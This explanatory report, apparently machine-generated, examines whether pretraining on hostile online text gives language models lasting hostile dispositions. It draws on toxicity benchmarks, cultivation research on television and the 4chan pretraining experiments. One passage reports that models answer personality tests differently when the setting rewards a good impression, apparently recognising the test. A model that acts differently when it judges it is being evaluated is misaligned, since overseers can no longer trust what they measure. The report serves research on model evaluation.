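# Does pretraining on hostile online discourse durably shape what a language model is disposed to do?

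## How a model is trained, and what would count as a lasting disposition

A large language model is a computer program that learns to write by predicting text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, most of it from the web, which contains a good deal of hostile discourse, meaning text that insults, threatens, demeans or provokes. Training on such text might leave the finished model with a lasting tendency towards hostility, or it might only teach the model what hostility looks like, which is useful for moderating comments or answering an angry customer.

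Hostile text makes up a small share of pretraining data. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) used an automatic classifier that rated 4.3% of the documents in the training data of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, as toxic, and 2.1% in an open replica of that data. A small share of a large corpus is still a lot of text. GPT-2's data included at least 40,000 documents that users had shared on r/The_Donald, a forum that Reddit quarantined.

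### From next-word prediction to an assistant

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure compares these probabilities with the actual next token. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. It is about 0.7 for a probability of 50% and about 4.6 for a probability of 1%. The procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the penalty slightly, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

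When two users are trading insults in a forum thread, training heavily penalizes a model for predicting a courteous reply, so the model learns how angry people write. It also learns to predict courteous language in a letter from a bank. Hostile text becomes likely in some contexts and remains unlikely in most others, which is why a model can write it without doing so by default.

Several researchers describe training in terms of characters. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. Inferring the persona helps a model predict the speaker's next words. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many such characters, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If they are right, any model trained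 on the web can play a troll, but that ability alone tells us little about the Assistant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* suggests that later training may instead build the Assistant from fragments of many speakers, in which case it inherits whatever values those fragments carry. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) treats how reliably a model stays in character as a separate question.

The Allen Institute for AI has published every training stage for one family of models, with the data for each. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages in the following order.

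- Pretraining covers up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers and other text.
- Midtraining adds 100 billion tokens of selected material, chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. Some of it already has the form of instructions and answers.
- A further 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on the size of the model, accustom it to long documents. The result is the base model.
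- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the base model on example conversations that show the wanted answers.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same request. Training makes the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely.
- In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward, for instance because a mathematical result is correct or a piece of code passes its tests.

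The last three stages together are called post-training. For the larger Olmo model, they took about nine days, compared with about 47 for all the earlier stages. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that "midtraining" has no standard definition, and uses it for any phase between the two with less data than pretraining and more than post-training. Continued pretraining, by contrast, is more next-word training on new text for a model that has already been trained.

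Post-training can change a model's apparent character a great deal, but the stage that changes it most varies. In *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024) used a personality questionnaire to track one base model, Llama 2 7B, through SFT and DPO. SFT cut its scores on three antisocial traits by 81% on average. DPO then changed no trait's score by more than three points out of a hundred, perhaps because the preference pairs contained high and low examples of each trait in nearly equal numbers. In Olmo's larger reasoning model, by contrast, the safety score hardly changed between SFT and DPO (64.8 to 65.3), then rose to 83.6 after a long run of reinforcement learning.

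### Hostile, emotional and shallow text

Studies in this literature often use hostile, emotionally charged and shallow text as proxies for one another. Hostile text attacks or provokes someone. Emotionally charged text expresses strong feeling, which a post about a parent's death can do without being hostile to anyone. Shallow text is short, catchy or trivial, like most viral jokes. A post can be all three, but a study that trains a model on popular tweets tests the effect of popularity, and its result applies to hostility only if someone has measured how hostile the tweets were.

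Hostile discourse includes both hate speech, which targets people for a protected characteristic such as religion or race, and toxicity, which in the technical sense covers rudeness of any kind. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study the most common toxicity classifier. Some of these papers are about hate speech, political incivility or the safety of language models, but report a toxicity score without mentioning the mismatch. The mismatch can be large. In one study that the review cites, the classifier's best F1 score against human judgements of incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress was 0.33. F1 combines misses and false alarms, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

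### How researchers score toxicity and personality

The classifier is Perspective API, a free online service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that would probably make someone leave the conversation. The service scores a short text for toxicity from 0 to 1, with separate scores for insults, threats, profanity and attacks on identity. Most studies count a text as toxic if it scores 0.5 or higher.

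Sources disagree about what the score means. According to the tool's documentation, as quoted by a user on GitHub, a score of 0.8 indicates that eight out of ten people would find the comment toxic. Hartmann and colleagues reject that reading because, they argue, Jigsaw scaled the scores against an artificial dataset, half toxic and half not, so the scores don't match either the agreement among readers or the severity of the text. In any case, readers often disagree about what is toxic. In the study behind *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), raters disagreed in some way on 85% of comments.

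The classifier also makes systematic errors. Merely mentioning certain groups can raise a sentence's score. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* reports a score of 32% for a harmless sentence that begins "As a Black woman" and 3% for the same sentence with "As a French man". The classifier does not take context into account, so a reply that condemns a slur can score as badly as the slur. It also misses politely worded hostility. This is the most serious error when studying what a model has absorbed, because a model that had learned to express contempt politely would get a low score.

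Scores from different years are not comparable either, because Jigsaw retrained the classifier without announcing every change. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored about 100,000 prompts from 2020. The number that counted as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, though the text had not changed. When they rescored the outputs of 37 language models in a public benchmark, one OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd. Researchers can repeat this rescoring only until December 31, 2026, when the service ends, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

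Those prompts come from RealToxicityPrompts, the standard test of whether a model produces toxic text. Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, and cut each in half, using the first half as the prompt. The model continues each prompt 25 times, by up to 20 tokens each time, and the classifier scores every continuation. One of the two main results, the toxicity probability, is the chance that at least one of the 25 is toxic. This strict standard makes models look worse than the share of continuations that are toxic would. With no prompt, GPT-2 had a toxicity probability of 33%, which works out to roughly 1.6% for any single continuation.

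*ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) is an attempt to cover politely worded hostility. The researchers collected 20 to 50 toxic sentences and 20 to 50 benign ones for each of 13 minority groups, then had GPT-3 write more like them. For part of the dataset, they made GPT-3 favour wordings that a classifier would misjudge. The dataset contains 274,186 statements, about half of them toxic, and 98.2% contain no slur or swearword. A typical toxic example praises a group's talent for sport but denies that it has any other talent. Perspective and other classifiers fail to flag such sentences, while human annotators labelled as hate speech 94.5% of the toxic examples they saw. ToxiGen contains only single statements about groups, so it includes no quarrels and nothing that resembles a model being spiteful to its own user.

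Personality questionnaires are another way to measure a model's dispositions. TRAIT, a test that Lee and colleagues built, expands 71 items from two human questionnaires into 8,000 everyday situations. It covers eight traits, made up of the "Big Five", such as agreeableness, and the Dark Triad of Machiavellianism (manipulation for gain), narcissism and psychopathy. Each situation has four possible responses, two typical of a person high in the trait being tested and two of a person low in it. The score comes from the probabilities that the model assigns to the responses, averaged over different orderings of them. When models answered in free text, they refused nearly half the questions in the original questionnaires and about 3% of those in TRAIT. Two psychologists who checked 200 items agreed with the high and low labels 97.5% of the time.

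TRAIT records which option a model picks. It does not cover long conversations, where the model may behave differently. The answers also depend on the setting described in the prompt. In *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026) gave TRAIT's Dark Triad items to seven models, first with an assurance that the answers were private, and then as part of a job application or a court evaluation. Most models scored lower when the setting rewarded a good impression and higher when it rewarded a bad one. Psychopathy scores shifted least consistently. A low score can therefore result from a mild disposition or from the model identifying the prompt as a test.

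### Recognising, producing on request, and producing unasked

A study that reports that hostile text "affected" a model may have measured how well the model recognises hostility, how readily it produces hostility when the prompt encourages it, or how often it is hostile without such encouragement. Most people mean only the last of these by a hostile disposition.

Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Data Management For Training Large Language Models*, cite experiments in which filtering toxic text out of pretraining made models less likely to write it but also worse at identifying it. Gehman and colleagues found a gap between invited and uninvited hostility when they continued GPT-2's pretraining on either non-toxic or toxic web documents. The table gives the toxicity probability over 25 attempts.

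| Version of GPT-2 | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| After more training on non-toxic text | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| After more training on toxic text | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.96 |

Further training on clean text removed nearly three quarters of the unprompted toxicity but only a third of the toxicity that followed a toxic prompt. Reporting only the unprompted result would have greatly overstated the effect of this training. Gehman and colleagues asked whether a model can ever fully "forget" toxic pretraining, but they could not answer this because they had no version of GPT-2 that had never seen toxic text for comparison.

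### Three tests of durability

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations. Researchers measure it by how often a model behaves that way over many prompts. To find out whether pretraining on hostile text produces a lasting disposition, they need at least two models whose training differs only in that text. They can then test the difference between the models in three ways.

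The first is post-training. Both models go through the same SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, and the researchers measure them again. If antisocial traits fall as much as they did in Llama 2, by 81%, a gap between the two base models could easily become too small to detect.

The model is then trained further on unrelated material, such as recipes or computer code. This may erase what is left of the difference, or it may weaken the polite behavior that post-training added, so that the difference shows again.

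The remaining test is indirect measurement, which looks for the disposition without asking the model about it directly. Researchers can change the setting so that the model has less reason to make a good impression, or they can examine its internal activity. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) used small classifiers to read the emotional content of a text from a model's internal state. The classifiers worked as well on base models as on instruction-trained ones, so instruction training had not created the representation of emotion. However, a model can recognize anger without being inclined to it. Persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits, are closer to disposition. *Story Imprinting* (2026) cites work by Moskvoretskii and colleagues in which these directions emerged early in pretraining and could still influence the model after post-training.

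Under these tests, a disposition is "removed" if it is no more detectable or recoverable than in a comparison model that never had the exposure. It is "masked" if ordinary prompts no longer show it, but internal measurements or indirect tests still detect it or further training brings it back. The comparison model is needed because enough of the wrong training will make almost any model hostile, whatever text it was first trained on.

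Suppose, with invented numbers, that model A read a corpus with 5% hostile forum posts and model B read the same corpus without them. After identical post-training, each gives a hostile reply to 4 of 1,000 ordinary prompts. The researchers then train both briefly on the same harmless cooking questions and repeat the measurement. Model A now gives 60 hostile replies and model B gives 5, so post-training had masked the disposition in A. If B had also risen to 60, the cooking questions would probably be the cause, and the forum posts would have made no visible difference. If both had stayed near 5, the researchers could say that the disposition was removed as far as this test can show, but they would still have to look inside the models.

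## How large and how lasting the effects of hostile media are on people

Researchers who study television can almost never compare groups that differ only in what they watched, the way one can compare two models whose training differs only in some forum posts. Nearly everyone watches television, heavy viewers differ from light viewers in many other ways, and researchers can't keep large numbers of people from watching for decades. Since the 1970s they have argued about whether a small association matters, which controls are fair, and whether more exposure always has a larger effect. The same three questions apply to hostile text in training data.

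### The claim that television makes the world look mean

George Gerbner and Larry Gross's cultivation theory holds that years of exposure to television as a whole, rather than to any one programme, gradually move viewers' beliefs towards the world that television depicts. The theory is about beliefs, not conduct. According to Museum.tv's *Audience Research*, Gerbner's group thought that heavy viewing made people insecure and mistrustful, but not that it made them aggressive.

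*Violence Profile No. 11* (Gerbner, Gross and colleagues, 1980) reported on violence in 1,674 television programmes broadcast between 1967 and 1979. In prime-time drama, 64% of major characters took part in violence as attackers, victims or both, while official figures for 1970 showed about one violent crime for every 300 Americans. The researchers then wrote survey questions with a "television answer". One asked whether a person's chance of being involved in violence in any given week was closer to one in ten or one in a hundred. One in ten was the television answer, and the researchers compared how often heavy and light viewers chose it.

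Their best-known measure, the Mean World Index, has three questions: whether most people would take advantage of you if they could, whether you can't be too careful in dealing with people, and whether people mostly look out for themselves. In national surveys from 1975 and 1978, the correlation between hours of viewing and this index was .12. A correlation, written r, is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when every increase in one comes with a proportional increase in the other.

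### Controls shrink the association

People with low incomes or little education tend to watch more television, and they also tend to trust others less. Some or all of the link between viewing and mistrust could therefore come from their circumstances. Researchers check this with a partial correlation, which estimates how closely two things would be related among people who are alike in some third respect. With V for viewing, M for mistrust and E for education, the formula is

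partial r = (r_VM − r_VE × r_ME) / √((1 − r_VE²) × (1 − r_ME²))

In the Mean World surveys, belief in a mean world had a correlation of .12 with television viewing and −.28 with education. If we suppose that the correlation between viewing and education was −.20, controlling for education reduces the .12 to .07. Education alone would then account for over two fifths of the original association, and income, age or neighbourhood might account for more.

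Several critics made this argument at about the same time, in an exchange that Jamieson and Romer (2014) summarize in *Violence in Popular U.S. Prime Time TV Dramas*. Doob and Macdonald surveyed people in Toronto and found that heavy viewing no longer predicted fear once they accounted for neighbourhood crime. Michael Hughes and Paul Hirsch each reanalysed the national surveys that Gerbner's group had used and found that the associations disappeared once they added demographic controls.

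Hirsch also looked separately at people who watched no television. If television cultivates fear, they should be the least fearful, but according to Potter's *Cultivation Theory and Research* (1994), Hirsch found that they were the most fearful and alienated group. Non-viewers may be unusual in other ways, but this would support the critics' main point that people who watch different amounts of television are different sorts of people.

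Controls did not always reduce the correlations so drastically. Potter's review includes four correlations from Gerbner's group whose median fell from .16 to about .10 under six simultaneous controls. In most of the studies he covers, controls reduced the correlations only slightly. The dispute was therefore partly about which controls and surveys to use, and partly about whether a correlation of .10 was worth defending.

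### Mainstreaming and resonance

Gerbner's group replied that the critics had averaged over people whom television affects differently. They proposed two patterns of such differential susceptibility.

"Mainstreaming" means that heavy viewing draws people from different backgrounds towards a common outlook. A chapter by Gerbner's group in Bryant and Zillmann's *Media Effects* (2002) gives an example from surveys in the 1980s. Among people who had not been to college, 53% of both light and heavy viewers scored high on the Mean World Index. Among people with some college education, 28% of light viewers and 43% of heavy viewers did, so the gap between the educational groups was 25 points for light viewers and 10 for heavy viewers.

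"Resonance" means television has more effect on people whose own surroundings match what it shows. Someone in a dangerous neighbourhood gets what Gerbner's group called a "double-dose" of the message. They used this idea to reinterpret the Toronto study, where the link between viewing and fear was strongest in high-crime areas. Their own 1979 survey had no crime figures, so they assumed that poorer city residents probably lived with more crime. The table shows the correlations they reported between viewing and an index of five questions about crime and violence.

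| Group | No controls | All controls |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | .16 | .10 |
| City residents with low incomes | .26 | .13 |
| City residents with high incomes | .05 | .00 |
| White adults | .15 | .11 |
| Non-white adults | .12 | .03 |

Among poorer city residents, half of the association remained after controls, while among richer residents none did. The overall figure of .10 does not show this difference. However, the index's internal consistency, a measure of how closely answers to its questions correlate, was only .34, and researchers usually want at least .7.

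Resonance predicts the largest effect among people who are already fearful for good reason. Mainstreaming predicts no effect on them, or even a calming one, since they are already at or beyond the common outlook. The reply's more general weakness is that the two ideas together can fit a positive, zero or negative correlation. Gerbner and colleagues stated openly that correlations in either direction could count as evidence of cultivation. With a theory this flexible, researchers need to specify in advance which groups will show which pattern, and Gerbner and colleagues generally did so afterwards.

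Some of the convergence may also come from a ceiling effect. In the 1979 survey, 84% of people with low incomes gave the television answer about their chances of meeting violence, whether they watched a little or a lot. That left little room for heavy viewing to raise the figure. Gerbner and colleagues acknowledged this possibility but preferred their own explanation.

Scholars are still debating cultivation theory. In 2026 Morgan, Perloff and colleagues reviewed its history in *Cultivation at 50*, and the journal that published the review asked Daniel Romer and half a dozen other scholars to respond. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Cumulative Exposure*, Romer responded that cultivation researchers have yet to fully appreciate mainstreaming.

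Romer and Jamieson had earlier tried to avoid the problem of comparing different people by comparing different years. They counted violent sequences in 475 hours of popular American dramas from 1972 to 2010, and matched the counts to the share of adults who told Gallup they were afraid to walk alone at night near home. A country's income, education and viewing habits change little from one year to the next, so they are unlikely to explain sudden rises and falls in fear. In years when drama was more violent than the long-term trend, more people said they were afraid, even after the researchers allowed for the real crime rate.

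But television violence did not predict whether people thought crime in their area was rising. According to cultivation theory, viewers become afraid because they come to believe the world is dangerous, but here fear changed without a matching change in belief. Jamieson and Romer suggest that drama frightens people directly by drawing them into its characters' experience. Their analysis covers only 25 years in which Gallup had asked the question, so something else that rose and fell with television violence could account for the result.

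### What a correlation of .107 amounts to

By the late 1990s there were enough studies for a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies and usually gives more weight to the larger ones. The average correlation over the first two decades of cultivation research was .09. The largest meta-analysis, from 2021, combined 3,842 effect sizes from 406 independent samples and found an average of .107. The average had changed little over the decades, even though television had changed enormously. *Cultivation and social media* (Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan, 2023), a similar meta-analysis for social media, reported an average of .123 across 66 samples. The association was stronger when researchers asked about specific kinds of content than when they asked about time online in general.

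Jamieson and Romer point out that nearly all the studies behind the early average measured viewing and beliefs at a single moment. Averaging over hundreds of samples gives a precise estimate but doesn't remove a confounder that most of the studies share, so the average alone doesn't show whether viewing causes the beliefs. The 2021 analysis also found larger effects in smaller samples, which could be because small studies that found nothing were less likely to be published, but could have other causes.

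Measurement error works in the opposite direction, because noisy measures weaken a correlation. Viewing figures are almost all people's own estimates. Potter describes a study in which viewers kept a diary and also rated how often they watched each type of programme, and the two measures agreed poorly except for cartoons. The correlation a study can expect to observe is the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If viewing reports had a reliability of .60, which is a guess, and the belief questions had .68, the figure for the Mean World Index, then a true correlation of about .17 would be observed as .107.

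The same .107 can look trivial or substantial, depending on how one expresses it.

- Squaring it gives the share of the variation in beliefs that goes along with viewing: .107² = .0114, or 1.1%. Almost 99% of the differences between people have nothing to do with how much television they watch.
- The standardized difference, 2r/√(1 − r²), is about 0.215. With two equal groups of heavy and light viewers, the group averages would lie about a fifth of a standard deviation apart. If we picked one person from each group at random, the heavy viewer would be the more mistrustful about 56% of the time.
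- If we divide people into a more mistrustful half and a less mistrustful half, about 55% of heavy viewers and 45% of light viewers fall into the more mistrustful half.

Squaring a correlation makes the effect look smaller than it is. Suppose someone tosses a five-cent coin and a ten-cent coin and keeps each one that lands heads up. The ten-cent coin matters exactly twice as much to the winnings, and its correlation with them is twice as large (.89 versus .45). The squared correlations are .80 and .20, which makes the ten-cent coin seem four times as important. In *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, Funder and Ozer (2019) describe squaring as a misleading way to report effects. They recommend judging a correlation by its concrete consequences. By that standard, they consider even .05 potentially important in the "not-very-long run", though very small for explaining any single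 event.

Small shifts in an average matter most at the extremes. Suppose that mistrust follows a bell curve and that people more than two standard deviations above the light viewers' average are mistrustful enough to cause trouble. About 2.3% of light viewers would pass that point, compared with about 3.7% of heavy viewers if their curve sits 0.215 standard deviations higher. That is roughly 14,000 more per million people, although hardly anyone could detect the difference between one light viewer and one heavy viewer. Gerbner's group made a similar argument in Bryant and Zillmann's volume, noting that a change of a few degrees in average temperature is enough to bring on an ice age.

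The same defence would make any small correlation important. Primbs and colleagues (2022) warn that such arguments can become a "blanket justification" for all small effects, and want researchers to judge effects relative to one another. The population argument also assumes that the effect is causal. If income and neighbourhood explain most of the .107, switching off every television would leave most of those 14,000 people as mistrustful as before. An effect also builds up over time only if each exposure adds to the last and nothing in between cancels it out, and a single survey cannot show whether this happens.

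### Dose, choice and direction

A dose-response relationship describes how an effect changes as exposure increases. A correlation summarizes it with a straight line, as though the fifth hour of television a day had as much effect as the first. Gerbner's group usually sorted people into light, medium and heavy viewers. Other researchers did the same, but the boundaries varied between studies. Potter describes one study in which heavy viewers were those who watched at least four hours a day, and another in which they were those who watched at least ten hours a week.

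Potter divided the viewers in a single dataset in four different ways, into three, five or nine groups, and found that he could get almost any pattern by moving the cut-off points. The relationship with viewing was never a straight line. For three of his four measures, the best simple curve was the reciprocal of viewing, 1 divided by the number of hours, which is steep at first and then nearly flat. It changes by 0.5 between one hour and two, but by only 0.05 between four and five. None of his curves explained much of the variation, so the exact shape remains uncertain. But if most of the effect comes with the first hour or two, researchers who compare moderate viewers with heavy ones will find very little.

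Gerbner's group had a related worry that even light viewers may watch several hours of television a day, and that all of them live among people who watch. A true comparison needs people with no exposure, but such people were rare in the United States and, as Hirsch's result suggests, atypical.

People choose what they watch (selective exposure), so fear may also cause viewing, as when a frightened person stays in at night and turns on the television. To find out which came first, Gerbner and colleagues followed 349 schoolchildren in New Jersey. Those who watched more in the second year were more fearful and mistrustful in the third, even after the researchers allowed for IQ, social background, and earlier fear and mistrust. But fear also seemed to lead children to watch more later. The researchers replied that both could be true, which is reasonable, but a correlation from a single survey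 then mixes the two effects and overstates what television does.

Gerbner and colleagues thought their best evidence for mainstreaming came from the same children. Among boys who watched a lot of television, those who had been relatively unafraid became more fearful, and those who had been very afraid became less so. The finding comes from only about 70 boys. Extreme scores also tend to move towards the average when people retake a test, although that alone would not explain why the shift was greater in heavy viewers.

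The kind of content may matter as well as the amount. *Television News and the Cultivation of Fear of Crime* used two national surveys and one of more than 2,300 Philadelphia residents. It linked fear of crime to watching local news, which covers a lot of crime, regardless of the local crime rate. This conflicts somewhat with the 2021 meta-analysis, in which beliefs were more strongly associated with total viewing than with viewing of particular genres. That difference has shrunk over the years, perhaps because audiences no longer all watch much the same thing.

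### Experiments on games and feeds

Experiments assign people to hostile or non-hostile material at random, so neither temperament nor neighbourhood can explain a difference between the groups. Psychologists have run many such experiments on violent video games. Typically, students play a violent or a non-violent game for a short time and are then given a chance to be unpleasant to a stranger, such as by choosing how loud a blast of noise an opponent will hear. These studies test whether hostile input produces hostile behaviour more directly than cultivation research does, though critics doubt that choosing a loud noise in a laboratory is good evidence about violence outside it.

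In 2010, the psychologist Craig Anderson and colleagues published a meta-analysis of experiments and surveys covering about 130,000 participants. They found a correlation of about .19 between violent games and aggressive behaviour. Christopher Ferguson, a long-standing critic of this research, reviewed 101 studies of children and adolescents in 2015 and put the figure at .06. Violent games would account for 3.6% of the variance in aggressive behaviour by the first estimate and 0.4% by the second. Part of the disagreement was over statistical controls, as it had been between Hughes and Gerbner. Ferguson favoured estimates already adjusted for other influences on aggression.

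Maya Mathur and Tyler VanderWeele tried to reconcile the two sides in 2019. They argued that both had focused too much on the average effect and whether it differed significantly from zero. Because effects vary between studies, Mathur and VanderWeele estimated the distribution of true effects and the share that exceeded a given size. On that measure, the rival meta-analyses gave largely the same result: violent games increase aggressive behaviour in the great majority of settings, but almost always by a small amount.

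It is harder to say how long the increase lasts. Anna Prescott and colleagues (2018) combined 24 studies that followed more than 17,000 young people for three months to four years. Playing violent games predicted later physical aggression, with a standardized coefficient of about .11 after controlling for participants' initial aggression and about .08 after further controls. But many participants presumably kept playing during the studies, so the result provides little evidence about what would happen if they stopped.

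In January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users for one week, and Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock reported the results in 2014. Facebook showed some users fewer of their friends' posts that contained positive words, and showed others fewer that contained negative words. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand words they wrote, and slightly more negative words. The opposite happened when Facebook withheld negative posts. The largest standardized difference was 0.02, about a tenth of the difference that corresponds to r = .107. The researchers argued that even an effect this small would influence hundreds of thousands of posts a day. However, they measured only word use, and people may write more gloomily to match their friends without feeling any worse. Much of the emotionally charged text they tested was also probably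 not hostile.

The human experiment closest to this report's question was published in *Science* in 2025. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues recruited 1,256 users of X during the 2024 US presidential campaign and had them install a browser extension. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic norms, and the extension moved those posts down in some participants' feeds and up in others'. After ten days, participants who saw less hostility felt about two points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about two points colder. The researchers compared this shift to roughly three years of change in the country as a whole. This is good evidence that hostile posts cause hostile feelings, because the participants did not choose the order of their feeds. The ten-day experiment cannot show whether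 the change would have lasted once the feeds went back to normal.

### Where the comparison with language models holds and fails

Small average effects matter for models, as they do for populations, because they add up over many cases. If a model gives a hostile reply 5 times in 10,000 rather than 4, no single user will notice, but it will produce 100,000 more hostile replies for every billion it writes. Studies of models, like studies of people, also need to test several doses. Comparing a model trained on no hostile text with one trained on a great deal can show that the text has an effect, but finding out whether the effect levels off or begins only above some threshold requires models trained on several amounts in between.

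Masking by post-training is similar to the ceiling effect in Gerbner's surveys. Once post-training has reduced two models' hostile replies to nearly zero, any difference between the models is hard to detect with ordinary prompts.

Confounding disappears only if researchers control the training. A frightened person may stay at home and watch more television, whereas a model does not choose what it reads. But its developers do, and a company that filters its data carefully may also put more work into post-training. Anyone who merely correlates the toxicity of released models with their training data therefore faces the same confounding problem as Hughes and Gerbner. Researchers who train the models themselves can assign the exposure to hostile text, measure it to the token and include a model that had none, which television researchers could never do.

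They can also overestimate their sample size. They can easily put 100,000 prompts to each of two models, but those answers come from only two training runs. Similarly, Jamieson and Romer had hundreds of hours of television but only 25 years to compare. In an experiment on pretraining data, the relevant sample size is the number of separately trained models, which is usually small because pretraining is expensive.

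The biggest difference is that a person has a character before the exposure begins. Television viewers can check what they see against their families, neighbours and memories, and most of them know that a crime drama is fiction. A language model starts pretraining with random parameters and has only text to learn from. Training also adjusts it directly to predict that text, whereas television viewers are not trained to predict what they watch. Because the human studies measure changes in people who are already formed, .107 is neither an upper nor a lower limit for models. Experiments that continue training a finished model on posts from X, like the "brain rot" study, resemble the human case more closely, because that model already has dispositions for the posts to change.

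The 0.215 in the human research also can't be compared directly with an effect measured in language models, because it is a fraction of the ordinary spread among people. Models have no natural population to provide a comparable spread, so a researcher has to choose what to divide by, and the variation between prompts will give a different number from the variation between training runs. Raw rates, such as hostile replies per thousand prompts, avoid this problem.

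## Models pretrained from scratch with measured amounts of 4chan

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained small language models from scratch on clean web text mixed with different amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum with few limits on what users post. Models trained on more 4chan text generated more toxic text. But after the same prompting, steering or post-training, models trained on a moderate amount of it generated less toxic text than models trained on none.

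### Twelve training runs

The clean text came from C4, a filtered collection of web pages, and the hostile text from three and a half years of posts on 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. All the models used the same design as OLMo-1B, which has about a billion parameters and is an older, much smaller relative of the Olmo 3 models.

Li and colleagues kept the amount of C4 constant and added 4chan until it made up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the training data. If they had replaced some of the C4 instead, a model might have got worse simply because it was trained on less clean text. The training sets ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, so the 10% mixture contained roughly 2.2 billion tokens of 4chan. They trained two models on each mixture, using different random seeds, for twelve runs in all. Each run took less than 12 hours on 16 Nvidia H100s.

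Adding 4chan text had little effect on the models' general ability. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing would score 25%, was 31.2% with no 4chan, 32.8% at the 20% dose and 31.4% at 25%. The average over eight other benchmarks stayed at 51% or 52%. The models also got better at identifying toxic statements as the dose rose. Consistent with this, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* had earlier found that filtering out toxic text weakens this skill.

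The researchers prompted the models with 3,000 prompts each from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts, then used Perspective API to score the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 100. Between the clean model and the 10% model, the score rose from 41.4 to 49.5 on ToxiGen and from 31.2 to 46.1 on RealToxicityPrompts. Because the researchers set how much 4chan data each model was trained on, this is good evidence that hostile pretraining text makes a base model more hostile, at least when a prompt invites hostility.

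The clean model's score of 41.4 looks high given that it had read almost nothing toxic. The hostile prompts in ToxiGen and Perspective's bias against mentions of minority groups may account for much of that score. The differences between models are therefore more informative than the absolute scores.

### Why more hostile text might make hostility easier to suppress

Li and colleagues expected the reversal because of a theory about how models store concepts. At each point in a text, a model's internal state is a long list of numbers that give a position in a space with many dimensions. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in this space, so that moving the state along one of them makes the text more formal, for example, or more toxic. A model has to represent far more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions can't all be at right angles to each other and some have to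 overlap. This overlap is called superposition, and Nelson Elhage and colleagues analysed it in small networks in 2022.

The researchers define the entanglement of a concept as its largest overlap with any other concept:

E_i = max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|

Here v_i is the unit vector for concept i, so v_i · v_j is the cosine of the angle between two concepts' directions. It is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for identical ones. The formula uses the absolute value because a direction opposite to "toxic" would also be hard to separate from it.

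If the directions for toxicity and politics had a cosine of 0.8, moving the model's state one unit away from toxicity would also move it 0.8 units away from politics. A developer who suppressed insults would therefore make the model worse at writing about elections. With a cosine of 0.1, this side effect would be small.

Some entanglement is unavoidable, and one concept can have an unusually clear direction only if others become more entangled. Three directions in a plane are least entangled overall when the lines through them are 60 degrees apart, which gives each an entanglement of 0.5. If two of the lines are only 20 degrees apart, the third can lie 80 degrees from both. Its entanglement then falls to 0.17, but that of the other two rises to 0.94.

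The general limit is the Welch bound. For N directions in M dimensions, the largest entanglement is at least

√((N − M) / ((N − 1) × M))

This follows from adding up squares. The squares of all N² products, including each direction's product with itself, add up to at least N²/M. Each direction's product with itself is 1, so the squares of the other N(N − 1) products add up to at least N²/M − N, and the largest of them is at least the average. With 12 directions in 4 dimensions, the total is at least 144/4 = 36, which leaves at least 24 for the other 132 products. Their average square is therefore at least 0.18, so the largest product is at least 0.43 in size, which corresponds to an angle of about 65 degrees.

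In a toy experiment, Li and colleagues trained tiny networks with a four-dimensional internal state on sequences from three artificial sources. Each source cycled through the same four symbols in its own order, so the networks had 12 features to represent. The researchers varied how much less data one source contributed than the others, and trained ten networks on each mixture. When that source was rare, its features were more entangled than the rest. As its share grew, their entanglement fell towards the average for the other features, about 0.8, which is nearly twice the theoretical minimum.

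By analogy, a model trained on filtered text has seen too little toxicity to represent it along a clear direction of its own. In the toy experiment, the rare features caught up with the others but did not overtake them. The experiment therefore supports including enough toxic text to avoid scarcity, but gives no reason to expect that adding more would help further.

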